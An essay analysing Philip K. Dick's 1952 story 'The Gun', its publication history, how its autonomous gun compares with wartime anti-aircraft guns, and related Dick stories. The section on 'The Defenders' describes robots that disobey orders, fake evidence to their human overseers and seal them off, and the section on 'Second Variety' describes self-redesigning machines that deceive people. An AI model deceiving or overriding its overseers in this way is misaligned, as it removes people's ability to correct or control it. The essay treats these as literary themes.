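# Philip K. Dick's "The Gun": a 1952 story about an automated weapon that outlives its makers

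## The story and its publication

Philip K. Dick's *The Gun* is a science fiction short story about an automatic anti-aircraft gun that keeps firing after everyone who could have switched it off is dead. The American pulp magazine *Planet Stories* published it in September 1952, when Dick was 23 and almost unknown. In the story, explorers from another star system come to inspect a burnt-out planet, and the gun shoots them down. They smash it so they can leave. As they fly away, a line of automatic carts sets out to repair it.

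An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. This is close to the Pentagon's definition, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes and explains for Congress. Human oversight is a person's ability to watch what a weapon does, correct it and switch it off. The Pentagon has a somewhat narrower category of "human-supervised" weapons, whose operators can monitor an attack and halt it. Dick's gun fits the definition of an autonomous weapon completely, and nobody is left on the planet to oversee it, so the story now reads as an early parable about such weapons, though the term did not exist when Dick wrote it.

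Dick's gun, made of gears and wiring, fits current definitions of an autonomous weapon, though people now associate the term with artificial intelligence. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that these weapons can be technically rudimentary and need not use AI. The committee's definition covers any weapon that a person activates and that is then set off by sensor readings matching a general description of a target, so even a land mine counts. The gun is also clearly autonomous under the American rules, because no person picked the explorers' ship as its target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that those rules distinguish autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who picks the target.

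### The plot

The ship has come because its crew saw an atomic explosion from their own system. Through the telescope they see fused grey slag stretching to the edge of the planet. The air is poison and the water has boiled away. Dorle, the chief navigator, wants to go home without landing. Fomar, the biologist, had hoped for edible legumes but says he won't find any here. Then Nasha, the vice-captain, notices a ring of white dots on the slag, and the Captain takes the ship as low as he dares for a closer look. The dots are the remains of a city. The Captain has just decided to turn back and is dictating a message saying so when an atomic shell hits the ship. A second shell nearly destroys it, and the crew only just manage to land.

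That night they try to work out who fired. They have every reason to think nothing can live on the planet, yet the two shots were perfectly aimed, and Nasha assumes that somebody saw them, decided to fire and pointed a gun. If the gun survived, she asks, why not people? Fomar answers that metal doesn't need air or food and doesn't get leukemia, without noticing that this is half the solution. Most readers will work out the answer well before the crew do. Steve (2019), in *Pulp SF Stories I'm Reading*, a review on the Mystery File blog, thought that any veteran of the genre would know at once that the gun was working on its own.

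In the morning Nasha and Dorle set out on foot with Tance, the archeologist, who has broken his glasses and can hardly see. On the way Nasha tells Dorle that the Captain is dying. She does not want the command, and proposes to declare herself the mate of whichever of Dorle or Fomar will take it. They pass a former farm in a valley whose rock walls may have deflected some of the blast, and then recognise the white stones in the distance. They have one hand weapon between them, but they go on because whoever fired on the ship presumably knows where it is and can destroy it at any time.

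The city is an irregular circle of charred foundations, perhaps four miles across. The gun stands among them, huge, intact and still turning on its base. Tance asks who fires it. Dorle says no one does, and he throws a rock into the air to demonstrate. The barrel swings after it at once. So the ship is safe on the ground, but the gun will fire on it as soon as it takes off.

Behind the gun, Tance finds a steel cover over a flight of stairs. Dorle uses the hand weapon to burn through the locked door at the bottom. Inside is a vault full of pictures in wooden crates, hundreds of drums of film, books, statues and jeweled crowns. The makers had put their culture underground and set the gun on top to protect it. Dorle compares the gun to the dragon that guards the treasure in legends. He has little sympathy for its builders, who he says were so sure that every visitor was an enemy that they set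 up a gun to shoot at anything that came along. Now, he says, their treasure will lie there until it rots.

Nasha realizes that the gun can hit only what is above it, so people on the ground can walk up and break it. She and the two men go back to the ship, where the Captain has died during the night and the crew have burned his body. The whole company then marches to the city with crowbars and hammers. They shatter the gun's sights, tear out the wiring, dent the gears and carry off the warheads. After five more days of repairs, the ship can fly.

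As the ship leaves the planet, Nasha tells Dorle that she has chosen him as captain because Fomar argues too much. On the last page, one half-broken detector on the gun picks up the roar of the ship, and the base strains to turn. A hundred miles away, a ramp opens in the slag and the repair convoy comes out, carrying spare parts and, in the last cart, atomic warheads. The story ends with the carts still on the road, and the crew never learn of them.

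### The treasure stays in the vault

The explorers leave without the artifacts. Some summaries have them fly off with the artifacts, an error that spoils the ending. The mistake is easy to make because in the final conversation Dorle talks about the books, music and pictures as if they were already in the hold. He says his people will take them home and study them, and will never be the same again. But Nasha answers that next time there will be no gun to shoot them down, and that they can land then and take the treasure. When Tance first saw the vault, he too wanted to go home and agitate for a mission to collect it all. *Planet Stories* also ran a teaser above the text saying that the return journey to pick up the treasure would be "a cinch".

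Because the treasure is still underground, the crew have every reason to send people back, and they will assure those people that the gun is gone. The next visitors will therefore arrive believing the planet is safe, whereas the crew had no opinion about its safety on the first visit. If the treasure were already on board, nobody would have a reason to visit the dead world, so the gun would be no great danger to anyone and the carts would be little more than a macabre last touch. Philip K. Dick Fans, a bibliographic site, correctly describes the explorers as going home to report a world ready for exploration, and notes that Dick "lets the story hang from there."

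### The planet is very probably Earth

Dick never names the planet, but he gives readers clues that his characters can't follow. The plainest is a block of concrete in the ruins with FRANKLIN APARTMENTS cut into it. Tance copies the letters down, and Nasha decides that this was the name of the city. The joke works only if the crew don't know English, and a little later Dorle can't read an inscription he finds on the vault door either.

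Another clue comes in the last conversation, when Dorle recalls a very old sculpture of a great winged creature with no head or arms, which he supposes have broken off. This is a fair description of the Winged Victory of Samothrace, an ancient Greek marble in the Louvre that has lost the same parts. The first picture the party uncovers, of a handsome boy in a blue garment, may be Gainsborough's *The Blue Boy*, which hangs in California, where Dick lived. This match is less certain, since Dick's boy smiles pleasantly and Gainsborough's is rather solemn.

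The crew are also bewildered by war. Nasha finds it hard to believe that the inhabitants bombed their own kind, and calls fighting within a race a strange evolutionary trait. Dorle has to imagine an army as an institution like the church or the state, with men trained to fight as a profession and honored for it. The crew have no human history behind them, although they have churches and states, and Dorle carries a weapon.

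Steve, the Mystery File reviewer, wasn't sure whether the crew or the planet was from Earth, but he thought it was the crew. This is understandable, since Dorle is tall and blond, Tance wears eyeglasses, the Captain dies of a heart complaint at almost sixty, and they all talk like Americans in a 1952 magazine. But Dorle says near the end that no ship from their system had ever come so far, and that they had no reason to suspect intelligent life there until they saw the glow of the explosion. Explorers from Earth would hardly say this about a planet that had an apartment house with an English name, and they would surely have recognised the statue. The World Dick Made's *The Gun*, a reader's guide, suggests, with a question mark, that the planet may be Earth in the far future after a nuclear war.

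The text doesn't support the "far future" description, because Dick never says how long the makers have been dead. The dust in the vault is inches thick and the wood of the crates has gone brittle, which suggests many years, but the film is still intact and the pictures are still bright enough to move the people who find them. If the planet is Earth, at least four years passed before the crew could set out to investigate, because the nearest other star is a little over four light years away and the flash had to reach their home first. Beyond that, the gap could be decades or centuries, and the story gives no basis for a specific figure such as a thousand years.

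### Publication

According to Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick wrote the 4,650-word story early in 1952, before he signed with the Scott Meredith Literary Agency that July. It was apparently his second published science fiction story, not counting some pieces in a college newspaper. The first, "Beyond Lies the Wub", had come out in *Planet Stories* two months earlier. "The Gun" appeared in the magazine's 25-cent September issue, with an illustration by Herman B. Vestal, just ahead of a longer story by Poul Anderson. In the comments under Steve's review, one reader remembers *Planet Stories* as a magazine of ray guns and skimpily dressed women that often printed better work than its covers suggested.

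Author Wars' *The Gun*, a list of editions, lists only one reprint in the next three decades, in the Australian magazine *Science Fiction Monthly* for August 1956. The story first appeared in a book in 1987, in *Beyond Lies the Wub*, the first volume of Dick's collected stories. Some sources date the volume to 1984, but SF Encyclopedia's *Dick, Philip K* gives 1987 for all five volumes. The wrong date may come from confusion with another Dick collection, *Robots, Androids, and Mechanical Oddities*, from 1984. Even then the story was hard to find, because the publisher, Underwood-Miller, sold the volume only as part of the set, for $125, and Author Wars' *Beyond Lies the Wub* lists just 800 sets of the trade edition. Later publishers reissued the volume under other titles, including *The Short Happy Life of the Brown Oxford* and *Paycheck and Other Classic Stories*.

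"The Gun" is now one of the easiest of Dick's stories to find because its American copyright appears to have lapsed. A magazine story from 1952 kept its American copyright past 28 years only if somebody renewed it. The volunteers who transcribed the story for Project Gutenberg, the free online library, found no evidence of a renewal, and Gutenberg put the text online in June 2009. Free audio recordings, 99-cent ebooks and cheap paperbacks from half a dozen small presses followed. The story may still be in copyright outside the United States.

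### Reception

Philip K. Dick Fans reports "little comment" on "The Gun", and no critic seems to have written about it at length since. Steve calls the story minor and notes that no important anthology has included it, but he thinks the vault gives it some poignancy and hints that Dick might have a future as a writer. Literature Frenzy's *The Gun by Philip K. Dick* (2025) is more favorable. It describes the story as classic pulp in which Dick manages to keep a worn-out premise, the expedition to a post-nuclear wasteland, fresh, and it treats the gun mostly as an obstacle for the expedition.

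The bookselling site Telltale Books comes closer to the modern reading. Its short note describes the story as an early example of one of Dick's preoccupations, machines that keep things running long after the people are dead, and raises the possibility that the machines killed them. Nothing in the story suggests that they did. Nasha and Dorle conclude that the inhabitants bombed each other, and the gun looks like a defence against those bombers.

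Academic critics have mostly been interested in Dick's other work. In *Philip K. Dick's Opus* (1975), an influential early essay, Darko Suvin treats everything from 1952 to 1962 as apprenticeship, and the short stories as clearly secondary to the novels. His examples of stories about militarism and the Cold War date from 1953 and after. Suvin's low ranking of the early work is reasonable for a writer whose best books came in the 1960s, and "The Gun" is plainly beginner's work in places. Nasha's choice of a mate and a captain at the same time leads nowhere, and the characters explain the theme to one another more than they need to.

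The omission of "The Gun" from *Nuclear Holocausts*, Paul Brians's annotated bibliography of atomic war in fiction, is harder to attribute to taste. The story is set entirely in the aftermath of an atomic war, and the bibliography is broad enough to include pornographic novels and a long series about a man with an armored van. It also has entries for ten of Dick's stories and novels, plus one that he wrote with Roger Zelazny. Brians may have left out "The Gun" because it was hard to find. He cites a book reprint for each of the six Dick short stories he includes, but before 1987 "The Gun" could be read only in an old copy of one of two magazines.

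## How the gun works, and how it compares with the guns of 1952

Dick never gives a technical description of the gun, but readers can work out most of what it does from details throughout the story. Some of these details come from the narrator and others from the crew, who are guessing and turn out to be badly wrong about how long the gun will last.

### Sensing and aiming

The gun is a huge mass of steel and glass on a slab of concrete. It turns in a full circle on a swivel base, and its barrel moves up and down. A network of rods, which the narrator calls a vane, sits on a high pole. The gun also has long tubes with lenses. Tance supposes that one is a telescopic sight, and he seems to be right, since the narrator later uses the same term.

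The vanes apparently work by sound. On the last page a half-broken "detector vane" picks up the roar of the departing ship, the only time the narrator says what a vane detects. Dick never uses the word "radar", although a network of rods on a pole could easily be a radar aerial. If the vanes work by sound, the gun was old-fashioned even for 1952, because armies had been replacing sound detectors with radar since before the Second World War.

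The crew deliberately tests the gun only once, when Dorle throws a rock. The vanes contract as the barrel follows the rock, and when the rock lands, the gun pauses and goes back to its slow circling. Dorle concludes that the gun reacts to anything that flies or moves above ground level. But the gun doesn't fire at the rock, and nobody remarks on this. Perhaps the rock was too small or too close, or it landed before the gun had finished aiming. Tracking and firing are evidently separate steps, and the test shows only what the gun will track. The ship is the only thing it definitely fires at in the story.

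Tance accidentally tests the gun a second time when he touches the end of one of the tubes. The barrel retracts, swings past the three explorers, clicks repeatedly as it pauses over their heads, and goes quiet, again without firing. Tance thinks he must have put his finger over the lens. If so, a gloved finger set off the same machinery as a flying object, which suggests that the sights detect little more than the presence of something.

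The gun was extremely accurate against the ship. The Captain worries that whoever fired had judged the distance as well as the direction, and he calls the two shots "perfectly aimed". Dorle later guesses that the gun detected the ship as soon as it entered the planet's gravitational field, and was probably aiming at it from the start. This is doubtful, because the first shell didn't hit until the Captain had brought the ship down as low as he dared, flown over the city and left the ruins behind. More likely, the ship was out of range until the Captain went down for a closer look.

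### The firing rule and the purpose

The gun's firing rule is roughly to shoot at anything flying overhead that meets some further condition, which the ship met and the rock did not.

Nothing in the story suggests that the gun can tell friend from foe. Nasha complains that "they" fired "without even knowing who we were or what we came for". She is right about that, but the gun fired automatically, with no people involved. Its firing rule has no end date, so the gun still applies it long after the war. The gun has nobody to report to, so no person learns that it has fired or can decide whether it should fire again.

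The makers' purpose for the gun is harder to establish. The crew think it was there to guard the treasure, and Dorle guesses that the makers hoped to come back for it. This is plausible, and the narrator later calls the gun a "guardian". But the gun stands in the center of a city, and Dorle supposes that there were once hundreds like it. It could have been built to defend the city, most of which is now gone, and the makers could have put their vault beside it because the spot was already well defended.

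If the crew are right about the gun's purpose, its firing rule serves that purpose badly. The gun wouldn't stop thieves on foot, and it doesn't react when the explorers break into the vault. It shoots at anyone who comes by air, whatever their intentions, including the explorers, who are the only people in the story who could preserve the treasure and who badly want to. They find the treasure only because the gun shot them down. The Captain was about to go home, so he would have left the treasure undisturbed if the gun hadn't fired.

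The gun would presumably have fired on its own makers too, if any had survived and flown back for their pictures. Dick doesn't mention a recognition signal or an off switch, but the makers could have had one that the explorers didn't know about.

The rule of shooting at everything in the sky may well have been sensible when the makers chose it. Dorle guesses that their enemy came by air, in projectiles of some sort. During such an attack, with friendly aircraft out of the way, the gun would mostly shoot at the enemy. After the war, the same rule means that it shoots at anyone who visits.

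### The blind spot and the repair convoy

Nasha's solution depends on the gun not targeting anything on the ground. She calls it "completely harmless" to anyone with a crowbar. Tance's accident might have made her more careful, since a man standing beside the gun had just set it moving. The crew also work in an alarming order, smashing the sights and gears first and removing the atomic warheads last. But the gun never fires on them, so she was right.

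Her plan fails because the gun is only one part of the weapon. The rest is underground, a hundred miles away, and the crew don't know it exists. When the broken vane picks up the sound of the ship and the base strains to turn, a red warning light comes on inside the wreck. A second light then comes on at the distant site, and automatic relays start the machinery that sends out the carts.

The second cart carries wiring cables and the third carries telescopic sights. Others bring relays, firing controls, tools, screws, bolts and pins, and the last cart holds warheads. Together, these supplies closely match what the crew destroyed or carried off.

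The warning lights are odd, because a light is useful only to someone who can see it, and the relays now send the carts without waiting for anyone. Perhaps the makers once had people watch for the light and decide whether to send the carts, or Dick may just have liked the image of a red light coming on in the dark.

After wrecking the gun, the crew spend five more days repairing their ship, and no carts appear, so damage alone evidently doesn't summon them. The alarm seems to go off only when a target passes and the gun can't respond. If the carts had come during those five days, the crew would have seen them and could have followed their tracks back to the ramp. Unluckily, the gun's repair begins just as the crew, the only people who could stop it, are leaving.

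Dorle had forecast that the gun would go on "until it wears out". That would be a fair guess about a machine with no maintenance, but this gun has a supply of spare parts and can outlast any of its components. It will stop for good only when the parts run out or the carts break down, and Dick doesn't indicate when that might be.

The story also ends before any repair takes place. The carts bring tools, but Dick doesn't describe anything that could use them. Still, it seems fairer to assume that makers who thought of spare nuts and bolts also thought of a machine to fit them than that the parts will go unused.

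### The guns of 1944

Armies had already automated much of this by 1952. In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless aircraft packed with explosive, at London. General Frederick Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft guns, later wrote that the obvious answer to this robot target was "a robot defense". Mindell's history of automatic control, *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (1996), describes the three inventions that came closest to providing one.

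The first was the SCR-584 radar. It rotated a slightly off-center beam thirty times a second. If the echoes showed that the target had drifted from the middle, motors turned the aerial back towards it. Once an operator had pointed the radar at an aircraft, the radar could follow it by itself.

The radar passed the target's position to the M9 gun director, an electrical computer that worked out where to aim so that shell and aircraft would meet. The basic sum was simple:

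*predicted position = present position + velocity × time of flight*

The director has to predict the target's position when the shell arrives, but the shell's time of flight depends on that position. The M9 director solved this by feeding each answer back into the calculation until the two figures agreed. Motors then pointed the gun.

The last invention was the proximity fuze, a miniature radar inside the shell that detonated it near the target. With older time fuzes, gunners had to estimate the range and set the fuze before firing.

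The M9 aimed as if its target would fly straight and level. Bomber pilots soon learned not to, but the V-1 had no pilot, so it was almost an ideal target.

The guns' success is easy to exaggerate. The most flattering figures come from a press conference held in September 1944 by Duncan Sandys, the junior minister coordinating the campaign against the V-1. Alexander reports them in *The Worsted Manufacturer, Roderick Hill and 'the most courageous decision'*, a history of how Britain reorganized its defences that July. Before the reorganization, the guns destroyed about 10 per cent of the V-1s they engaged. In the weeks after it, they destroyed 17, 24, 27, 40, 55, 60 and finally 74 per cent.

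A claim that the guns shot down nearly two-thirds of the flying bombs by the end of August is therefore roughly right for the V-1s they engaged in the last weeks of the month, but much too high for the whole campaign. Between 15 July and 5 September the guns destroyed 1,198 of the 3,791 V-1s the defences observed, just under a third. Fighters destroyed another 847, and balloons 176. Mindell gives the guns a similar share, 34 per cent, from 17 July to the end of August.

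Even with the new equipment, the big fixed guns needed 100 to 150 shells for each V-1, down from 600, according to Alexander. Dick's gun hits a spaceship with both of its shots.

The robot defence also needed many people. When almost 1,000 guns moved to the coast in July, 23,000 men and women went with them, about 23 per gun. Operators still had to choose the target and pick out the right blip on the radar screen. They had to track by eye when echoes from the ground confused the radar or when several aircraft flew close together. According to Mindell, American officers and engineers from Bell Labs, which had designed the M9, visited that summer and reported that the system required an unreasonable amount of concentration.

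People also handled the problem of telling friend from foe. At first the gunners could fire only if they had positively identified a V-1 and no British fighter was chasing it. Then Air Marshal Roderick Hill, who commanded the air defences, ordered the guns to the coast and the fighters out of their way. As Alexander explains, the new gun belt ran from 10,000 yards out at sea to 5,000 yards inland. Fighters crossing it had to stay above 5,000 feet and other aircraft above 10,000. The V-1s came in at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, so anything at that height was almost certainly a flying bomb, and the gunners could fire freely.

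For a few weeks, then, one strip of the English coast had a rule close to the one in Dick's story. The rule was reasonably safe there because Hill kept his own aircraft out of the strip and could change the order whenever he liked. In the story, nobody is left to keep the sky clear or cancel the order.

Mindell notes that the real shells had a self-destruction mechanism, which set them off after a fixed period if the proximity fuze found no target.

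### The Skysweeper

In April 1945 Ivan Getting, who ran much of the wartime radar work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the US Navy that its operators could no longer make good use of all the information radar gave them, and proposed automating more of their work. Mindell observes that this suited the plans for demobilization, "when men left the services but the machines remained".

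By the early 1950s the US Army had a gun even closer to Dick's, the 75-millimeter M51 Skysweeper. When the 32nd Antiaircraft Artillery Brigade (1954) invited reporters to watch it fire on the Norfolk coast, the brigade's fact sheet called it the first weapon with radar, computer and gun on one carriage. The Skysweeper loaded itself, could find an aircraft 15 miles away in fog or darkness, and could fire 45 rounds a minute at anything within four miles. Unlike the gun in the story, it could fire at moving targets on the ground, such as tanks.

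The Skysweeper needed two operators, although the fact sheet described its operation as "almost entirely automatic". The radar operator pushed a button to start the aerial sweeping the sky. When an aircraft appeared on the screen, he stopped the sweep with a foot pedal, which the Army called a "dead man" pedal, and lined up the radar more exactly. When he took his foot off, the radar began to follow the aircraft, and the computer kept the gun pointing at where the aircraft would be. Once the aircraft came within range, one of the operators pressed the firing button, and the gun kept firing by itself.

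The Skysweeper also needed constant attention between battles. Its two magazines held 11 rounds each, together enough for about half a minute of firing. The crew filled them by hand, according to Military Periscope, a reference site on weapons. The maintenance course lasted 48 weeks, one of the longest in the Army, and each gun section had its own mechanic.

| Task | Skysweeper | Dick's gun |
|---|---|---|
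| Finding aircraft | Radar, with an operator watching the screen | Vanes and sights |
| Choosing a target | Operator | Automatic |
| Tracking and aiming | Radar and computer, after the operator lines up the radar | Automatic |
| Decision to fire | Operator | Automatic |
| Loading | Automatic, from magazines filled by hand | Not described |
| Repair | Mechanics | Carts bring parts and tools |
| Fresh ammunition | Crew | The last cart brings warheads |

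Dick's gun differs from the guns of his day in two main ways. It fires without a human decision, and it needs no people to supply it or keep it in working order. Its atomic shells were only slightly ahead of their time, since the US Army test-fired one in 1953.

Removing the human decision to fire was probably the easier change. The Skysweeper's computer already aimed the gun, and an engineer could surely have replaced the firing button with a switch that closed when an aircraft came within range. The gun would then have been very dangerous to friendly aircraft, but if its crew had died, it would have emptied its magazines in half a minute and stopped. Nobody in 1952 could have built machines to do the work of a mechanic with 48 weeks of training, and without such machines Dick's gun could not have kept working after its crew was gone.

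There is no evidence that either real gun inspired the story. The Army first showed the Skysweeper to the public in 1953, after the story had appeared, so Dick can't have got the idea from press coverage. The coverage does sound like him, though. Time magazine wrote that the new gun "acts human in a baleful way", and described its antenna peering around the sky until it suddenly "stops and stares". In the story, Nasha says of the gun in the ruins, "It's listening to us, watching us."

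Missiles quickly made the Skysweeper obsolete, according to the U.S. Army's *RIA Self-Guided Tour* (2019), a guide to the museum pieces at Rock Island Arsenal. The Army began to phase out the gun in the late 1950s and had deactivated every unit by the early 1970s.

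## Similar stories, and which ones the weapons debate cites

Science fiction writers had been using the idea of a machine that outlives its makers for decades, so Dick didn't need to get it from the Army. He used it again at least three times in the three years or so after "The Gun". People who want a Dick story to illustrate the dangers of autonomous weapons choose one of those later stories, "Second Variety".

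### Earlier machines without people

Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, trace the idea of machines that both reproduce and evolve back to the 1860s. One of their examples is E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live underground and a worldwide Machine meets all their needs. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine, and everything collapses when the apparatus itself breaks down. The repair convoy at the end of Dick's story does the same job, but it still works when nobody is left to benefit.

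By the late 1930s, American magazines were printing stories about robots in places where no people were left. In Robert Moore Williams's "Robots Return" (1938), three robots from a distant planet visit Earth to find out where they came from and learn that humans designed them. Dick's explorers also search the ruins of a dead planet, but they never learn who built them.

Joseph Kelleam's "Rust" appeared in *Astounding Science-Fiction* in October 1939. Harris (2020), in *"Rust" by Joseph E. Kelleam*, found it moving, even though its heroes, the last three robots on Earth, are killing machines more than twelve feet tall. They try to build more of their kind before they corrode, and fail. Black Gate's *A Whole World of Metal Men?* explains that their makers built them "able to kill but not to create". Dorle expects Dick's gun to wear out too, but he doesn't know about the spare parts.

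Two stories from the early 1950s are even closer to "The Gun". In Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" (1950), an automatic house keeps making breakfast after an atomic bomb has killed the family, until a fire destroys the house. Walter M. Miller's "Dumb Waiter" came out in *Astounding* in April 1952, five months before "The Gun". After a war, Miller's pilotless bombers keep flying missions although they have no bombs left, and robot police enforce the rules of a nearly deserted city. The hero wants to reach the central computer and change its instructions, whereas Dick's explorers attack the gun with crowbars and never consider reprogramming it.

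Dick wrote "The Gun" early in 1952, so he may have finished it before he could have read Miller's story. Either way, he was far from the first to write about machines, or even weapons, that keep operating without people.

### Robots that stop the war

In Dick's "The Defenders", which *Galaxy* published in January 1953, the Americans and Russians have lived underground for eight years, believing that robots called leadys are fighting an atomic war on the surface. The leadys actually stopped the war as soon as the people had gone below. They had been told to carry it on, but they first tried to work out what it was for, and decided that it had no purpose except perhaps to use up human hatred.

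Since then the leadys have destroyed the weapons that arrive from underground, looked after the cities and faked the war news. One team photographs a table-top model of a ruined San Francisco, though the real city is intact. Their reports also describe a new Soviet mine that chases anything that moves. The mine is the closest thing in the story to Dick's gun, but the leadys presumably made it up.

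The wasteland is therefore real in "The Gun" but staged for film in "The Defenders". In "The Gun", Tance finds a piece of a windmill in a burnt-out valley on the way to the city. When the Americans in the later story reach the surface, they look down on a green valley with its windmill still standing.

The people underground try to supervise the leadys. Security officers call them down for questioning and study their films and air samples, but the leadys supply the films and samples too. Commander Franks, who conducts the interrogations, complains of having to take it all "secondhand". The people underground begin to discover the hoax when they measure something for themselves. Franks passes a leady a metal plate that shorts it out, and soldiers check the leady with a radiation counter. They find that it isn't radioactive, although it has supposedly come straight from an atomic battlefield.

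In "The Gun", no one oversees the weapon because everyone who could is dead. In "The Defenders", the human overseers are alive and eventually become suspicious, but the machines still fool them for eight years.

Stopping the leadys is difficult even after the truth comes out. They are not allowed to harm people, so none of them shoots back when soldiers open fire on them in a warehouse. But they can still lie and shut people in. While the Americans are admiring the view, the leadys use heat bombs to seal the tunnel behind them, so Franks can't go back down and use his discovery to win the war, as he had planned.

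Dick plainly sides with the robots, and Franks makes it hard for the reader not to. But the happy ending depends on the leadys being right about history. They believe that humanity's hatred is nearly exhausted and that it is about to unite, and the story bears them out when a few stranded Americans and Russians agree to share a village. If the leadys had been wrong, the people underground would have had no way to overrule them.

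The gun has the opposite fault, since it can't evaluate the purpose of the war or detect that the war is over. If it could, it might have stopped firing long before the explorers arrived.

### Killing machines that redesign themselves

Dick's "Second Variety", published in the May 1953 issue of *Space Science Fiction*, is much bleaker. The Russians have almost won an atomic war when the American-led side introduces the claws, small metal spheres with spinning blades. The claws are built to find the warmth of living things and attack soldiers and rats alike, so their targeting rule is nearly as crude as the gun's.

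American soldiers protect themselves with a tab, a wristband whose radiation disables any claw that comes near. The claws will attack a man who loses his tab "no matter what his uniform". The tab works as a recognition signal, which Dick never mentions in "The Gun".

Automatic factories deep underground make the claws. People stay away because the claws are too dangerous to approach, so nobody is watching when the factories start to design new types. The first claws were slow, and the Russians shot most of them. Later ones hid in the ash and slipped into bunkers when somebody opened the lid. The newest look like people, including a wounded soldier with a crutch and a small boy called David who carries a teddy bear. They have lead linings, so the tabs no longer work on them, and they kill people on both sides.

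The new types can also pass up one target to reach a better one, which Dick's gun couldn't do. A David spends an afternoon walking beside Major Hendricks, an American officer on his way to negotiate with the Russians, without attacking him. Rudi, a soldier on the Russian side, thinks it was hoping Hendricks would lead it into a bunker full of people.

Tasso, who appears to be a young Russian woman, carries out the most damaging deception. Hendricks is injured, and his rocket has only one seat. He lets her take the rocket and tells her how to find the secret Moon base where the American government is hiding, because she promises to send help. Then he sees several more Tassos walking towards him.

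Dorle describes the gun as "a machine that was made to do a job". Rudi says almost the same about the claws: "They're machines with a job." But Hendricks wonders whether they are a new species that will replace humanity.

For most of "Second Variety", Rudi could be right, since the claws' new disguises still serve their original job of finding and killing people. The best evidence against him comes on the last page, when Hendricks realizes that one of the factories designed Tasso's bomb to destroy other robots. The claws' makers never asked for machines that would fight one another. But Dorle's description of the gun remains accurate to the end of "The Gun". The convoy surprises the reader, but it too only does what somebody built it to do.

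Nobody in the story finds a way to stop the claws as a whole. The tabs work only until the factories produce robots that the tabs don't stop. Soldiers can shoot the robots one at a time, if they recognize them, but more keep coming.

### Factories that won't stop

"Autofac", which *Galaxy* published in November 1955, is about factories, but its plot may be the closest of the three to that of "The Gun", because in both stories a rule that made sense during a war does harm after it. In "Autofac", engineers set up a network of automatic factories during a war to keep people supplied. Five years later the factories are still making and delivering goods, and they are using up the raw materials that the survivors need to produce anything themselves.

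The survivors start by destroying a delivery. The truck radios its factory and unloads an identical replacement. They then pretend to be disgusted by the milk, and the factory gives them a complaint checklist. The factory has a procedure for customers who dislike a product, but apparently none for customers who want it to stop production. In a blank space on the form, the men write that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled".

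The nonsense gets the factory's attention, and it sends a humanoid machine to collect more information. This machine can hold a conversation but can't handle abstract ideas, and the men fail to persuade it to shut the network down. Still, people in "Autofac" can talk to the machines, which no one in "The Gun" can do.

Next the men trick neighboring factories into fighting over scarce materials. This seems to work until they explore the ruins of one factory and find a hidden level still running, sending out metal seeds that will grow into miniature factories. Taylor and Dorin note that the story ends with a vision of these seeds going into space. The crew in "The Gun" make a similar mistake when they smash the machine they can see and miss the supply system underground, but the men in "Autofac" discover their mistake.

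Dick said in 1976 that he had wondered whether fully automated factories might develop something like the survival instinct of living things. The gun shows no sign of such an instinct. It doesn't defend itself against the crowbars, and damage alone doesn't bring the carts.

### The simplest of the four

The gun never lies, learns or changes its goal, which makes it easier to defeat than the machines in the other three stories. Once the convoy has repaired it, it will presumably ignore people on the ground as it did before, so a second expedition could land out of range, walk to the city and smash it again. The same method might not work against the claws, because the factories would probably have changed the design by then.

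But the next expedition will think the gun is already destroyed, because the explorers wrongly concluded this on their own. The gun is therefore a danger to the expedition without deceiving anyone, whereas the leadys and the human-looking claws have to deceive people to succeed.

The same simplicity limits what "The Gun" can illustrate. A writer who wants an example of a weapon that tricks its operators or improves its own design can find both in "Second Variety" instead.

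### What people cite instead

Writers on autonomous weapons don't seem to cite "The Gun". Limited, preliminary searches of books, papers, campaign material and journalism on the subject found no mention of it. The searches could easily have missed a passing mention in a book, but the story clearly isn't a standard example.

"Second Variety" does come up. Vanderbilt University Libraries' exhibition page *Second Variety* calls the story "a cautionary tale about autonomous drones, AI warfare, and unchecked machine evolution". The vocabulary is modern, but the description is fair, and some of the story's claws do fly.

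Pete Dolack, an activist and writer, discusses the story at more length in an essay for ZNetwork, a left-wing site. He is struck by the excuse Dick's soldiers give for the claws, that the Russians would have invented them otherwise. Dolack thinks people in any country can talk themselves into terrible weapons this way. He also argues that nobody could control autonomous weapons once unleashed.

Dick's stories support Dolack's first point better than his second. In "Second Variety", the tabs give the Americans some control over the early claws. They lose it after letting the factories design and build new types unsupervised. The gun is also fully autonomous, yet a ship's crew with hammers can disable it in a day, and only the hidden repair system makes it a lasting problem.

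Campaigners have used Bradbury as well. In April 2025 Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, published an article about the Mechanical Hound from his novel *Fahrenheit 451* (1953), an eight-legged robot with a needle in its snout that the authorities use to hunt down dissidents. Human Rights Watch used the Hound to argue that governments could turn such machines on their own people in peacetime, a danger that an anti-aircraft gun like the one in Dick's story would illustrate poorly.

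However, the Hound is a less clear case of an autonomous weapon than Dick's gun, for which nobody picks targets. In the novel, people can set the Hound to hunt a particular person by scent. The American rules classify weapons by who picks the target, so the Hound would arguably count as semi-autonomous when used this way.

Writers rarely explain why they didn't cite something, so the reasons for the neglect of "The Gun" can only be inferred. Availability must have played some part. "The Gun" didn't appear in a book until 1987, whereas "Second Variety" was in a collection of Dick's stories by the late 1950s and in *The Best of Philip K. Dick* in 1977. The Vanderbilt exhibition shows "Second Variety" in a 2002 volume of selected stories that leaves out "The Gun". "Second Variety" was also made into a film, *Screamers* (1995), which did badly at the box office but still got a sequel.

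This can't be the whole explanation now that Project Gutenberg offers both stories free. "Second Variety" is also better known and better liked. In 2004 it was a finalist for a retrospective Hugo, one of science fiction's main awards.

Another likely reason is that the gun doesn't rebel. The Vanderbilt page emphasizes that the claws exceed their programmed limits. Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films, is probably the most famous fictional weapon of this type, and it turns on its makers. Taylor and Dorin discuss "Second Variety" and "Autofac" but not "The Gun", which is reasonable in a history of machines that reproduce and evolve.

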